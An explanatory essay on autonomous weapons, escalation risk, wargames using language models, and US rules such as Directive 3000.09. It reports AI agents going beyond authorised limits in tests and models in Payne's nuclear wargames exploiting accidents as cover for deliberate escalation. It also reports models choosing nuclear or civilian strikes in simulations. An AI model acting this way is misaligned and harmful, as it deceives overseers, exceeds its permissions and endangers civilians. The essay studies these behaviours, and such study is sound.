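Scharre measures a weapon's danger partly by how much damage it can do between when it starts to fail and when somebody stops it. That damage depends on how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel, and how long people take to intervene. Suppose a drone carries eight missiles and starts firing one at the wrong target every 30 seconds. A supervisor who stops it within two minutes prevents half the attacks. If jamming has cut the radio link, the drone can fire all eight in under four minutes.

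Single-use munitions limit the damage in a different way, because each can hit only one target and an officer who learns of a mistake can stop launching more. The HARM, an American missile that homes in on radars, flies for about four and a half minutes, and its operator aims it at a known or likely radar. A Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, and the officer may be unable to recall Harpies already in the air. He could then spend two hours telling the other side that the attacks are over while they continue.

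People can notice that something is wrong without knowing what to do about it. Scharre uses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as an example. Within 13 seconds, several failures had combined and the automatic safety systems had responded. The operators took eight minutes to discover that one crucial valve was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. They were in the control room with the instruments in front of them, whereas a minister who hears that one of his drones has destroyed something across a border may know only what the enemy's television is reporting.

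In the Cold War, people often had a little more time. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. He was right, because Soviet satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Scharre writes that an autonomous system in Petrov's place would have done "whatever it was programmed to do."

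That answer isn't conclusive, because a programmer might have included a rule to distrust warnings of very small nuclear attacks. Petrov also didn't control any missiles, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. The case is better evidence for the value of a pause. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), physicist Jürgen Altmann and political scientist Frank Sauer point out that ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, which left time to check the alarm. Both belong to a committee that campaigns for robot arms control. They fear that opposing swarms close to each other would have to react to signs of attack within a split second. A glint of sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame could then start the shooting.

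Giving the decision to people doesn't help much if they are also rushed. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacking F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The captain ordered the crew to fire, and the missiles killed all 290 people on board.

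People decided to attack in the Vincennes case, so it wasn't an autonomous weapon failure. If anything, the case supports those who want machines to check the judgment of frightened people, because the computer's altitude reading was correct. But a correct altitude doesn't identify an airliner, and the case doesn't show whether an automatic system would have held fire. Such a system might have treated an unidentified aircraft heading for the ship during a battle as a threat.

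The United States said the shootdown was a mistake, and Iran said it was deliberate. Yet Iran didn't start a wider war with the United States, and about two weeks later it accepted a ceasefire in its long war with Iraq. Some historians think Iranian leaders took the shootdown as a sign that the Americans were about to join the war on Iraq's side, and that this helped persuade them to stop fighting. A government may therefore back down even when it believes an accidental attack was deliberate, especially if it is exhausted and facing a much stronger opponent.

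### From flash crash to "flash war"

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes. Writers on autonomous weapons use this "flash crash" as the model for a "flash war", in which opposing machines escalate a fight before people understand what is happening.

According to the first official explanation of the crash, as Scharre describes it, a program completed a large sale in 20 minutes instead of the usual several hours. Its users could have set it to take price and time into account but hadn't. High-frequency trading programs then reacted to the sale and to one another, and prices collapsed. Five years later, American prosecutors charged a trader in London with manipulating the market, and a senior regulator held him at least partly responsible for the conditions behind the crash. Other researchers point to a combination of causes.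 The crash may therefore have involved an instruction carried out too literally, deliberate deception and competing programs reacting to each other, but nobody has established how much each contributed.

Altmann and Sauer give a smaller example with a clearer cause. In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook was listed at $23.7 million on Amazon, although neither program was broken. One seller eventually noticed and changed the price before anyone bought the book.

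A similar loop between weapons is easy to write down. In this invented case, one side's software answers every shot with an average of 1.2 shots, and the other side's answers with 0.9. After both have responded, the number of shots has grown by a factor of

1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08

An 8 per cent rise doesn't sound like much. But if each round takes ten seconds, there are 60 rounds in ten minutes, and

1.08^60 ≈ 101

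so the exchange is about a hundred times as violent by the time a minister has reached the phone. If the second side answers with 0.8 shots instead, the factor is 0.96 and the exchange dies out. A small change in one setting can decide whether a single shot leads to a battle. Neither side knows the other's setting, though, and each may be tempted to raise its own in order to deter the other.

Some differences between war and automated trading make runaway escalation less likely in war, and others make it more likely. Drones run out of ammunition, while a trading program can keep placing orders. Governments can also respond to an attack with less force, or not at all. But exchanges can suspend trading when prices fall too fast, and Altmann and Sauer credit these "circuit breakers" with keeping the 2010 crash from getting worse. No outside authority can do the same in a war, so each army would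 have to build its own means of pausing its weapons and trust the enemy not to exploit the pause.

Altmann and Sauer accept that their argument doesn't apply when only one side has autonomous weapons. A swarm attacking a militia armed with rifles may kill many people, but no enemy swarm will react within a split second. The danger is greatest between well-armed states, including those with nuclear weapons. Altmann and Sauer expect that swarms could threaten missile submarines or the systems that command nuclear forces. Even if such an attack would probably fail, the possibility could make a government more nervous, and so more likely to mistake a stray drone for the start of a disarming attack.

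### Software that exceeds its instructions

During 2026, AI software agents, programs that carry out a series of actions to reach a goal, repeatedly went beyond what people had authorised them to do. Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons* reports that Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, told the news agency AFP that such software had behaved well beyond the limits its designers had set. The agents weren't weapons, but he asked people to imagine the risk if developers built equally unpredictable ones into a weapon. According to an Arabic version of the interview on Al-Manar, a Lebanese news site, this behaviour occurred in test environments.

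The comparison is fair for a weapon that would make its own plans. An agent with a broad goal and many possible actions can find a method its designers didn't think to forbid, and a commander might learn about it from a neighbouring government's protest. The comparison is much less apt for a munition with a fixed target profile, which can hit the wrong radar but can't switch to attacking a power station in another country as an easier way to silence the radar. It also can't be used to estimate how often a weapon would fail, because the agents had different tasks and safeguards.

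In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) think that people worry too much about physical weapons and too little about software that attacks computer networks. An armed drone that escapes control still needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance, so they consider one such drone "more like an industrial accident" than a catastrophe. Software, by contrast, can copy itself and keep going. They are probably right about how much damage one drone can do directly. But if the drone sinks a warship during a crisis, the crew's government may do far more damage in response than the drone could.

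### Why most accidents don't start wars

Sceptics can point out that truly accidental wars are very rare. The Cold War produced many false alarms and no nuclear war. Leaders usually know that a war would be damaging, so they have good reasons to accept an explanation for an incident, even one they don't fully believe.

That record is reassuring, but like the short series of drone tests in Crimea, it can't rule out a substantial risk. If each of 20 serious incidents had a 14 per cent chance of starting a war, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance that none of them would. More importantly, the record comes from crises in which people generally had time to question the information from their machines, so it is weaker evidence about weapons designed to act before anyone can do that.

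A government can also disown an error by attributing it to software. Critics often object that this excuse lets political leaders escape blame at home, but it may help prevent a war. If the enemy believes that software chose the wrong target, it can accept an apology and compensation without looking weak.

But a government that attacked on purpose could offer the same excuse. Scharre makes a similar point about the 1983 alarm. Soviet leaders could have called Washington, but the Americans would have denied launching missiles whether they had or not, so their answer would have been nearly worthless.

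Expensive actions are more convincing. Suppose the enemy thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an attack was deliberate. If guilty and innocent governments would both blame the software, hearing them do so leaves the chance at 20 per cent. But suppose that 90 per cent of governments would ground their whole drone fleet after a genuine fault, and only 10 per cent would do so after a deliberate attack. If the fleet stays on the ground, the chance that the attack was deliberate falls to

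(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.03

A government that fears an attack may be unwilling to ground its drones, and one that has lost contact with them can't ground them quickly.

Sceptics also argue that losing a machine provokes less anger than losing a crew. On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, while the United States said it had been over international waters. President Trump approved strikes on Iran, then called them off shortly before they were due. He said the strikes would probably have killed about 150 people, which was out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. Simulated crises have tested the same idea with more players and under more controlled conditions.

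The case suggests that leaders have more room for restraint when a downed aircraft has no crew, but they can still come close to war. Trump said the strikes were only minutes away. The lack of a crew may also have made Iran more willing to fire, since an Iranian commander said his forces had spared a crewed American aircraft nearby. If replacing crewed aircraft with drones made shootdowns five times as common, and each was a quarter as likely to start a war, the overall risk of war from shootdowns would rise by 25 per cent.

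The US drone that Iran shot down in June 2019 was unarmed and killed nobody. If an autonomous drone were to destroy a radar by mistake and kill four people, the drone's owner would have lost nothing and could easily stay calm, but the other government would have to decide how to respond to the deaths.

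## What do war games and simulations show about escalation?

A war game puts players in an invented crisis, gives them a set of possible responses and records their choices. Armies use war games to rehearse plans and look for unforeseen consequences. Researchers also run them as experiments, and have recently used language models, the software behind chatbots, in place of human players.

Playing a war game once can show that a particular route to war is possible. If officers simulating a blockade end up bombing a port that none of them meant to bomb, planners have learned something, even if no later game repeats it. Researchers can also run the same crisis many times, changing one detail at random, to learn how much that detail affects decisions. But a game can't show how likely a war is, because its designer chose the crisis, the available responses and when play stops, and because the players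 know that nobody will die.

Most of the recent games give a language model a crisis and test what strategy it would recommend to a government or choose in its place. Autonomous weapons have a different job, and a munition with a fixed target profile, for example, doesn't choose a strategy at all. If a model threatens nuclear war too readily in a game, that is a good reason to keep it out of a president's briefings, but it isn't evidence about whether a loitering munition can tell a lorry from a bus.

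### When the lost aircraft has no crew

In *Wargame of Drones*, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg (2020) used war games to ask national security professionals how they would respond after an enemy shot down an American military aircraft. The scenarios differed only in whether the aircraft was a drone or had a crew, which he assigned at random. According to *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's account of a talk he gave, none of the teams that lost a drone proposed a retaliatory strike, while every team that lost a crewed aircraft chose to retaliate.

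Such a clean split would be convincing even with few teams. Suppose there were eight, four in each group, and four of the eight retaliated. There are 70 ways to pick four teams out of eight. If the crew made no difference, the chance that all four retaliating teams came from the same group would be

2/70 ≈ 0.03

Lin-Greenberg (2022) also checked the war game results against a survey experiment. He concluded in War on the Rocks that drones can make a crisis more stable than crewed aircraft would.

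In *Game of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg argues that drones make disputes more frequent, because leaders are more willing to send uncrewed aircraft, but also less intense. He doesn't think they make the world calmer overall. The shootdown scenario tests only the claim about intensity, since the aircraft is already lost when the players decide how to respond.

The result also applies only to the side that has lost a machine, so it gives little reason to expect restraint from a government just after a foreign drone has killed its radar crew.

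In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a study for the American research institute RAND, Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) considered crises in which autonomous systems face each other. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, in an article that discusses RAND's war game, expects that machines in such crises will have to deter both people and one another. Wong and colleagues seem more worried about escalation than Lin-Greenberg is. They recommended that militaries evaluate how new systems, and new ways of using them, could escalate a conflict, and learn from past cases where autonomous systems attacked friendly forces or civilians by mistake.

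These two lines of work don't necessarily conflict. Officers who discuss a lost drone around a table may well decide not to retaliate, but if machines on both sides have already fired, the officers no longer have that choice. Wong and colleagues also recommended playing more scenarios, so their game is better used to find possibilities to test than to measure how often machines escalate.

In another RAND study, *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) changed the rules of a commercial tabletop game to add remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles to small battles. Such a game can suggest tactics, but it can't show how often a real vehicle would attack the wrong target, because the game's designers must specify how well each vehicle sees and shoots.

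### The first games with language models

Much later work builds on a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues. In each simulation, one model played eight invented countries over 14 days, and each day the countries picked from 27 possible actions (Elbaum and Panter, 2025, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*). The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, starting from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack, and ran each simulation ten times. All five models escalated at first, and none calmed the crisis down over the two weeks.

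*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. Violent or nuclear actions were rare, but the scoring gives them a lot of weight. Nuclear escalation scored 60 points and de-escalation as little as −2, so it would take thirty de-escalatory actions to offset one nuclear attack. A high average could therefore come from a model that is slightly aggressive every day or from one that is peaceful for two weeks and then launches a nuclear attack, and these patterns would require different safeguards.

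In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave AI models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and changed their answers when the scenario changed. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the models as significantly more aggressive. Those models are now several generations old, and most later studies had no human players, so there is little evidence on whether current models escalate more or less than people would.

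### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

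By Payne's count, models used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. That figure may be too high, because he seems to have counted every move above a certain rung of the escalation ladder, and some of those moves only threaten larger strikes. After 268 moves that threatened or used nuclear weapons, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved concessions, even when it was losing.

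The study is especially relevant to unintended attacks because the game had a small probability of replacing a model's choice with a more violent one. The game informed only that model of the accident. At least one accident happened in 86 per cent of the games. The models sometimes tried to exploit their accidents. In one game, Claude reasoned that its own accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing".

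Accidents also caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a campaign of battlefield nuclear strikes in the other, and the accident rule turned both into all-out war. Payne describes these wars in some footnotes as GPT-5.2's own choices, but he makes clear in the main text that the accident rule caused them. Gemini chose the third war. The rule probably overstates the danger from accidents because it only made actions more violent, while in a real crisis a fault may also stop a weapon from firing.

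Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of the eight that had a deadline. Its median peak escalation level per game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one, on a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario. But a player about to lose on the final turn has little reason to hold back, because the game ends before it faces any consequences.

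In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) isolated the effect of a known ending in a much simpler game. In each round, each of two players chose whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ended as soon as either attacked. The best outcome for a player was to attack an opponent who did nothing, and the worst was to do nothing and be attacked. He used four models and ran 80 games of each version.

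| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
| Two players, told that there are ten rounds | 100% |
| Three players, unknown length | 81% |
| Two players who can exchange messages, unknown length | 42.5% |

A player who expects an attack in the last round of a game has a reason to attack in the round before, and so on back to the start. Governments seldom know which round is the last, so games with a fixed ending may well make war look more likely than it is, though an ultimatum could have a similar effect in a real crisis. War was much less common in games with nonbinding messages, which suggests that a phone line between capitals may be worth having even if either side could lie on it.

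### One model, three results

Jensen and colleagues tested eight models on 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. Some of the team work for Scale AI, which has Pentagon contracts for planning software. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested a single decision, the last move of a board game in which only the model's side has nuclear weapons and launching them wins the game at no risk.

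GPT-5.2 took part in both studies and in Payne's.

| Study | GPT-5.2's decision | How often it chose nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One response to a crisis | Used them in under 2% of answers |
| Payne | A series of moves against another model | Reached the level of tactical use or higher in 64% of its games |
| Touchent | The last move of a game that a launch would win | Launched in 93–100% of runs, depending on scenario and language |

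The table compares different measures, and it is hard to tell from them whether GPT-5.2 is cautious or reckless. The game's design seems to matter at least as much as the model.

The length of the game explains part of the difference. Payne's games contained about 31 decisions on average, counting both sides. If each decision had a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, and the decisions were independent, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

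1 − 0.98^31 ≈ 0.47

Across the eight models in Jensen and colleagues' study, nuclear threats and nuclear use made up between 8 and 23 per cent of answers. If the chance of either were 10 per cent per decision, the chance of at least one nuclear threat or use in a game of about 30 independent decisions would be 96 per cent. A tendency that looks harmless in a questionnaire could therefore show up in nearly every long crisis.

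The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice.

The models' answers also varied with the country they advised. On average, they threatened or used nuclear weapons in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, since states have different nuclear policies and good advice might reflect them. Elbaum and Panter note that in an earlier benchmark by Jensen and others, which covered foreign policy more broadly, models were most aggressive when playing the United States or Britain. A model's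 caution about nuclear weapons may therefore be a poor guide to its advice on intervention.

### How much the wording matters

Elbaum and Panter partly repeated Rivera's experiment with one small model, Mistral-7B, and tried to make it less aggressive. They ran ten simulations with each change. Asking the model to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted reduced its average escalation score by 57 per cent. Reducing the randomness of its answers almost to zero cut the score by 48 per cent. Giving it a short summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8 per cent.

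The de-escalation instruction also eliminated nuclear attacks, but from a small base. Without it, each country made 0.08 nuclear attacks per simulation, so eight countries in ten simulations made about

0.08 × 8 × 10 = 6.4

attacks in total. If most of those came from one or two simulations that went badly wrong, ten simulations without any could be luck. Escalation still rose over the 14 days, only more slowly. The scores also don't show whether the countries achieved anything, and a country could keep its score low by letting a neighbour take its territory.

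Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but their results don't fully support this. If fifty words of instructions can make a model much less aggressive, a different fifty may make it more aggressive, and an impatient government would choose which to use.

Touchent's experiment shows that even a change of language can affect how often a model launches. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning the board game, it launched in 40 per cent of 30 runs in English and in none of 30 in Japanese. Adding an instruction to do all its reasoning in English raised the launch rate to 93 per cent. With the same English text but an instruction to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37 per cent. The effect was far from universal, since five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

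Touchent's prompt didn't mention civilians or ethics. In the 13 English runs where Sonnet's output mentioned moral considerations anyway, it launched once. In the other 17, it launched 11 times. This suggests that leaving victims out of a game's description may produce more violence, but it doesn't prove that moral language caused the restraint, because the model wrote its reasoning and its decision together.

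### Choosing a refugee camp from a list

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, described the victims in more detail. He cites John Emery's hypothesis that people escalate more in abstract, computer-assisted games because such games hide the human suffering. In Drinkall's simulation, a model played six countries in an air war for 14 turns, and each country took three actions per turn from a list of 30. Five actions were strikes on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Another five were strikes on places with both civilian and military uses, such as bridges and power stations, which can be lawful targets. He ran 30 simulations with each of three models.

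| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Average civilian strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about 67% | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.50 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about 17% | 0.90 |

Each simulation allowed up to 6 × 14 × 3 = 252 actions, and picking them all at random would produce an average of 42 civilian strikes, so even LLaMA avoided these targets most of the time. But the strikes on civilian and dual-use targets became more harmful as the war went on. Drinkall roughly estimates, based on past attacks, that average civilian deaths per strike rose from about 17 in the first four turns to 28 in the last five.

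Half of the 30 options were strikes, which Drinkall accepts may have encouraged aggression. Newer models might do better than these three. The study had no human players for comparison, so it can't show whether officers given the same list would have chosen fewer civilian targets.

Drinkall's study is the closest of the language-model studies to the question of civilian protection, but it covers planning attacks rather than carrying them out. The model selected a target labelled "refugee camp", whereas a munition typically errs by misidentifying a civilian lorry as a military one. The model's mistake should be fairly easy to block, because a program like Arkin's governor could reject every target with a civilian label. But the school in Minab was labelled wrongly, and Drinkall's simulation can't test for that error because all its labels are correct.

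### Games that would tell us more

A single crisis could still involve both autonomous weapons and advice from language models. Suppose an autonomous drone destroys a coastal radar by mistake and kills the radar's crew, and officers on the other side ask a language model what to do. Payne's accident rule comes closest to this situation, but models made all the decisions in his games. A government would need to know whether officers who read a model's advice retaliate more often than officers who don't.

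An experiment could test this by adapting Lin-Greenberg's method. Every team would learn that a foreign aircraft had destroyed the radar and killed four people. The researchers would randomly vary whether a pilot or software chose the target, whether the other government blamed a malfunction, and whether it grounded its fleet. Half the teams would get advice from a model, and models would also play the same game alone. The players could wait, ask for more information or negotiate privately, and they wouldn't know when the game would end.

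The main obstacle is the number of people required. If 60 per cent of teams retaliate against a pilot's attack and 30 per cent against a software error, researchers would need about 42 teams in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. With five officers per team, one comparison would require 420 officers. This helps explain why researchers use language models, which can play thousands of games cheaply. Models are useful for identifying variations that seem worth testing, but their results alone can't show what officers would do.

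Testing the weapons requires a different kind of simulation. An army could connect the real control software of two drone fleets to simulated sensors, feed one fleet a false radar signal, and count how many shots each side fires in reply. It could then cut the radio links, add fishing boats, or announce a truce halfway through. The army would have to guess at the enemy's software, but it could measure whether its own drones fire an average of 0.8 or 1.2 shots in reply to each enemy shot.

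## Which rules would keep leaders answerable and protect civilians?

Suppose an army tests its drones in such a simulation and learns that they fire 1.2 shots for every shot they receive. Somebody needs the authority to order a lower setting, and somebody should have to answer if nobody does. Proposed rules range from a phrase in a Pentagon directive to an international ban. A good rule would reduce civilian deaths, identify who must answer for a wrongful attack, and leave people enough time to stop an exchange of fire before it grows, but few proposals do all three.

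### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy from 2012 that the Biden administration updated in January 2023. Weapon designs must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't require a person to approve every attack. It allows autonomous weapons that pass certain reviews, though a former official whose office rewrote it recalls in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon thought it prohibited such weapons.

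Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, points out that the word "appropriate" has lacked a clear definition. A pilot who watches one lorry for ten minutes has surely exercised judgment, but a commander who sends munitions to search a district for two hours could claim the same. Some flexibility makes sense, because a ship's missile defences and a drone over a town need different kinds of supervision. But it is hard to show that anyone has broken such a vague standard. American allies use similar language. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", while NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. None of these phrases specifies how long someone must look at a target or how senior the person responsible for the attack should be.

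Other parts of the directive are more useful. People who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must do so with appropriate care and follow the laws of war (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). That covers the commander and the operator, but probably not the minister who demanded quick results. In a letter published by his office (2026), Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, credits the directive with ensuring that weapons work as intended, stay within geographic limits, can be stopped and resist enemy manipulation. These requirements probably protect civilians better than the phrase about judgment does, and a weapon that people can stop is also less likely to start a war.

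The directive leaves out a lot of software. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system. Under that definition, the Pentagon might have had to review Maven, the software that recommended striking the school in Minab, as it would a missile. Reviewers might have missed a single outdated entry, but they could have tested whether Maven warned its users about old intelligence.

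### From approving to monitoring

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, describes a future with much less human involvement. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the unpublished document contrasts today's systems, where a human initiates actions, with future ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems".

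Approving and monitoring differ in what happens when the person does nothing. Suppose software proposes 100 wrong targets and a busy supervisor fails to respond to 30 of them. None of those 30 attacks goes ahead if each needs her approval, but all 30 do if the software attacks unless she objects. Under the second arrangement, attacks also go ahead when the radio link fails, unless the designers have programmed the weapon to hold fire without it.

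A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and that the department's AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets. This doesn't necessarily contradict the doctrine, which is partly about the future, because the official was describing current practice. The statement also covers only AI, and a gun like the Phalanx can select targets without it. The doctrine warns against relying too much on AI and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't provide any. It does make commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their areas, so someone is answerable for those decisions, though below the political leadership.

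On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline of 3 September and required a review every year after that. As of early December, the Pentagon doesn't seem to have published the new version. It may have finished the rewrite without releasing it, since it approved the targeting doctrine without telling the public. If so, outsiders can't tell whether the 2023 safeguards still apply.

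Most of the memorandum's section on accountability concerns Americans' rights. It prohibits using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and holds commanders and agency heads accountable for meeting "these obligations". The memorandum addresses foreign civilians only indirectly, through a general requirement that AI systems operate in accordance with the law and a hope that AI will make attacks more precise. It also requires "controllability", defined as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. This requirement would help prevent escalation if the new directive applied it to weapons that have lost their radio links.

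Gallego sent Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth six questions about the rewrite. He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in countries that host American forces, whether allies are briefed about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group has its own staff working on civilian harm. The last question matters a lot because the teams that did this work have been cut back. He also raised a danger that most safety rules don't address. If a civilian death could lead to the United States losing a foreign base, an enemy has a reason to trick an American weapon into killing civilians there.

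Even good guidelines need people to apply them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. Ten projects are too few to show how common these problems are, and some were at an early stage. The Pentagon division that helps teach the guidelines had permission to hire ten staff in 2023, but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest.

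### What Congress could require

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would turn much of the directive into law. The bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds specific requirements. According to Liang, operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The bill would also prohibit using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but would still allow its use in choosing nuclear targets. The House committee's version is less demanding and mostly instructs the Pentagon to update the directive. Liang thought the Senate version's passage through Congress was uncertain.

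The requirement to keep records is especially valuable because it would help an inquiry trace a death to the settings people chose. But a munition may destroy its only log when it explodes, so the army would have to store the settings elsewhere before launch.

The bill would also set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Suppose that a fault causes one wrongful strike in every 1,000 attacks, and 20 near misses for each wrongful strike, so that 2 per cent of attacks involve a near miss. If attacks are independent, then after 100 of them

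chance of having seen a wrongful strike = 1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 10 per cent

chance of having seen a near miss = 1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87 per cent

An army that records near misses would therefore probably get a warning before anyone died. But the army has to notice them, and a munition with no video link may pass very close to a bus without anyone knowing. The Pentagon's operational testing office, which would check the weapons under realistic conditions, also faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

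Hegseth plans to put the military's drone programmes under a new Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set a deadline of 7 January for choosing the command's first commander. The officials who wrote the memo plan to consult Congress about the command's powers, but they wrote that without legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

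It is unclear how much Congress could do to stop this. Vincent writes that a new combatant command requires authorisation in law. The National Law Review says the president can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, though special powers over budgets and purchasing may need new legislation. Either way, the Senate would have to confirm the four-star commander, and senators could publicly question the nominee about error rates and civilian deaths.

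A single commander might make it easier to find out who is responsible, but perhaps only for building the weapons. A separate section of the Senate bill would create a similar command that prepares forces for other commands to use in operations. One officer could then say that he only supplied the drones, and another that he used them as instructed. The mission statement for Hegseth's version emphasises cheap, scalable drones and "winning the cost exchange". Cheap weapons make frequent attacks more likely, so the commander should also have to report total civilian deaths.

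### May a supplier set the limits?

The Pentagon also spent much of 2026 disputing whether a company can restrict how the military uses its software. Anthropic's model, Claude, had been part of Maven, but the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Hegseth wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use". After negotiations failed, he designated Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain in March. The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars (Military Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

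Two courts reached different results under different laws. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority reasoned that Anthropic could train its contractual restrictions into the model, so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. Anthropic said it was considering its options, including an appeal to the full court.

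Neither ruling settles whether AI is reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Anthropic says it isn't yet. If the company is right, its refusal could save lives, and engineers who know how often their software fails have good reason not to sell it for this purpose. But an unexpected refusal can also kill people, for example if an interceptor won't fire at a drone heading for a block of flats. A refusal is much safer if the company states it before signing the contract, so that the army doesn't discover it in battle.

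Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, welcomed the ruling because "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command". This position has a serious democratic argument behind it, since voters can remove a government but not a software company's executives. Those executives might also drop a restriction if a large enough contract depended on it. A company's refusal also doesn't bind its competitors or stop an army from using a simpler munition without a language model.

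But the argument also makes it harder for the government to avoid blame. The White House memorandum says that no supplier may be able to disable an AI system or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A minister who insists on complete control of the settings can't very convincingly blame the manufacturer for them. So those settings should appear in rules that somebody outside the Pentagon can check.

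### Approving every strike

Many people prefer a rule that a human must approve each attack. This can protect civilians and show who made the decision if there are enough staff and a working radio link, but otherwise the approval can easily become a formality. Rahel Hassen writes on allAfrica that a nominal supervisor who can't understand or influence what the system does offers little protection, and automation bias makes this worse.

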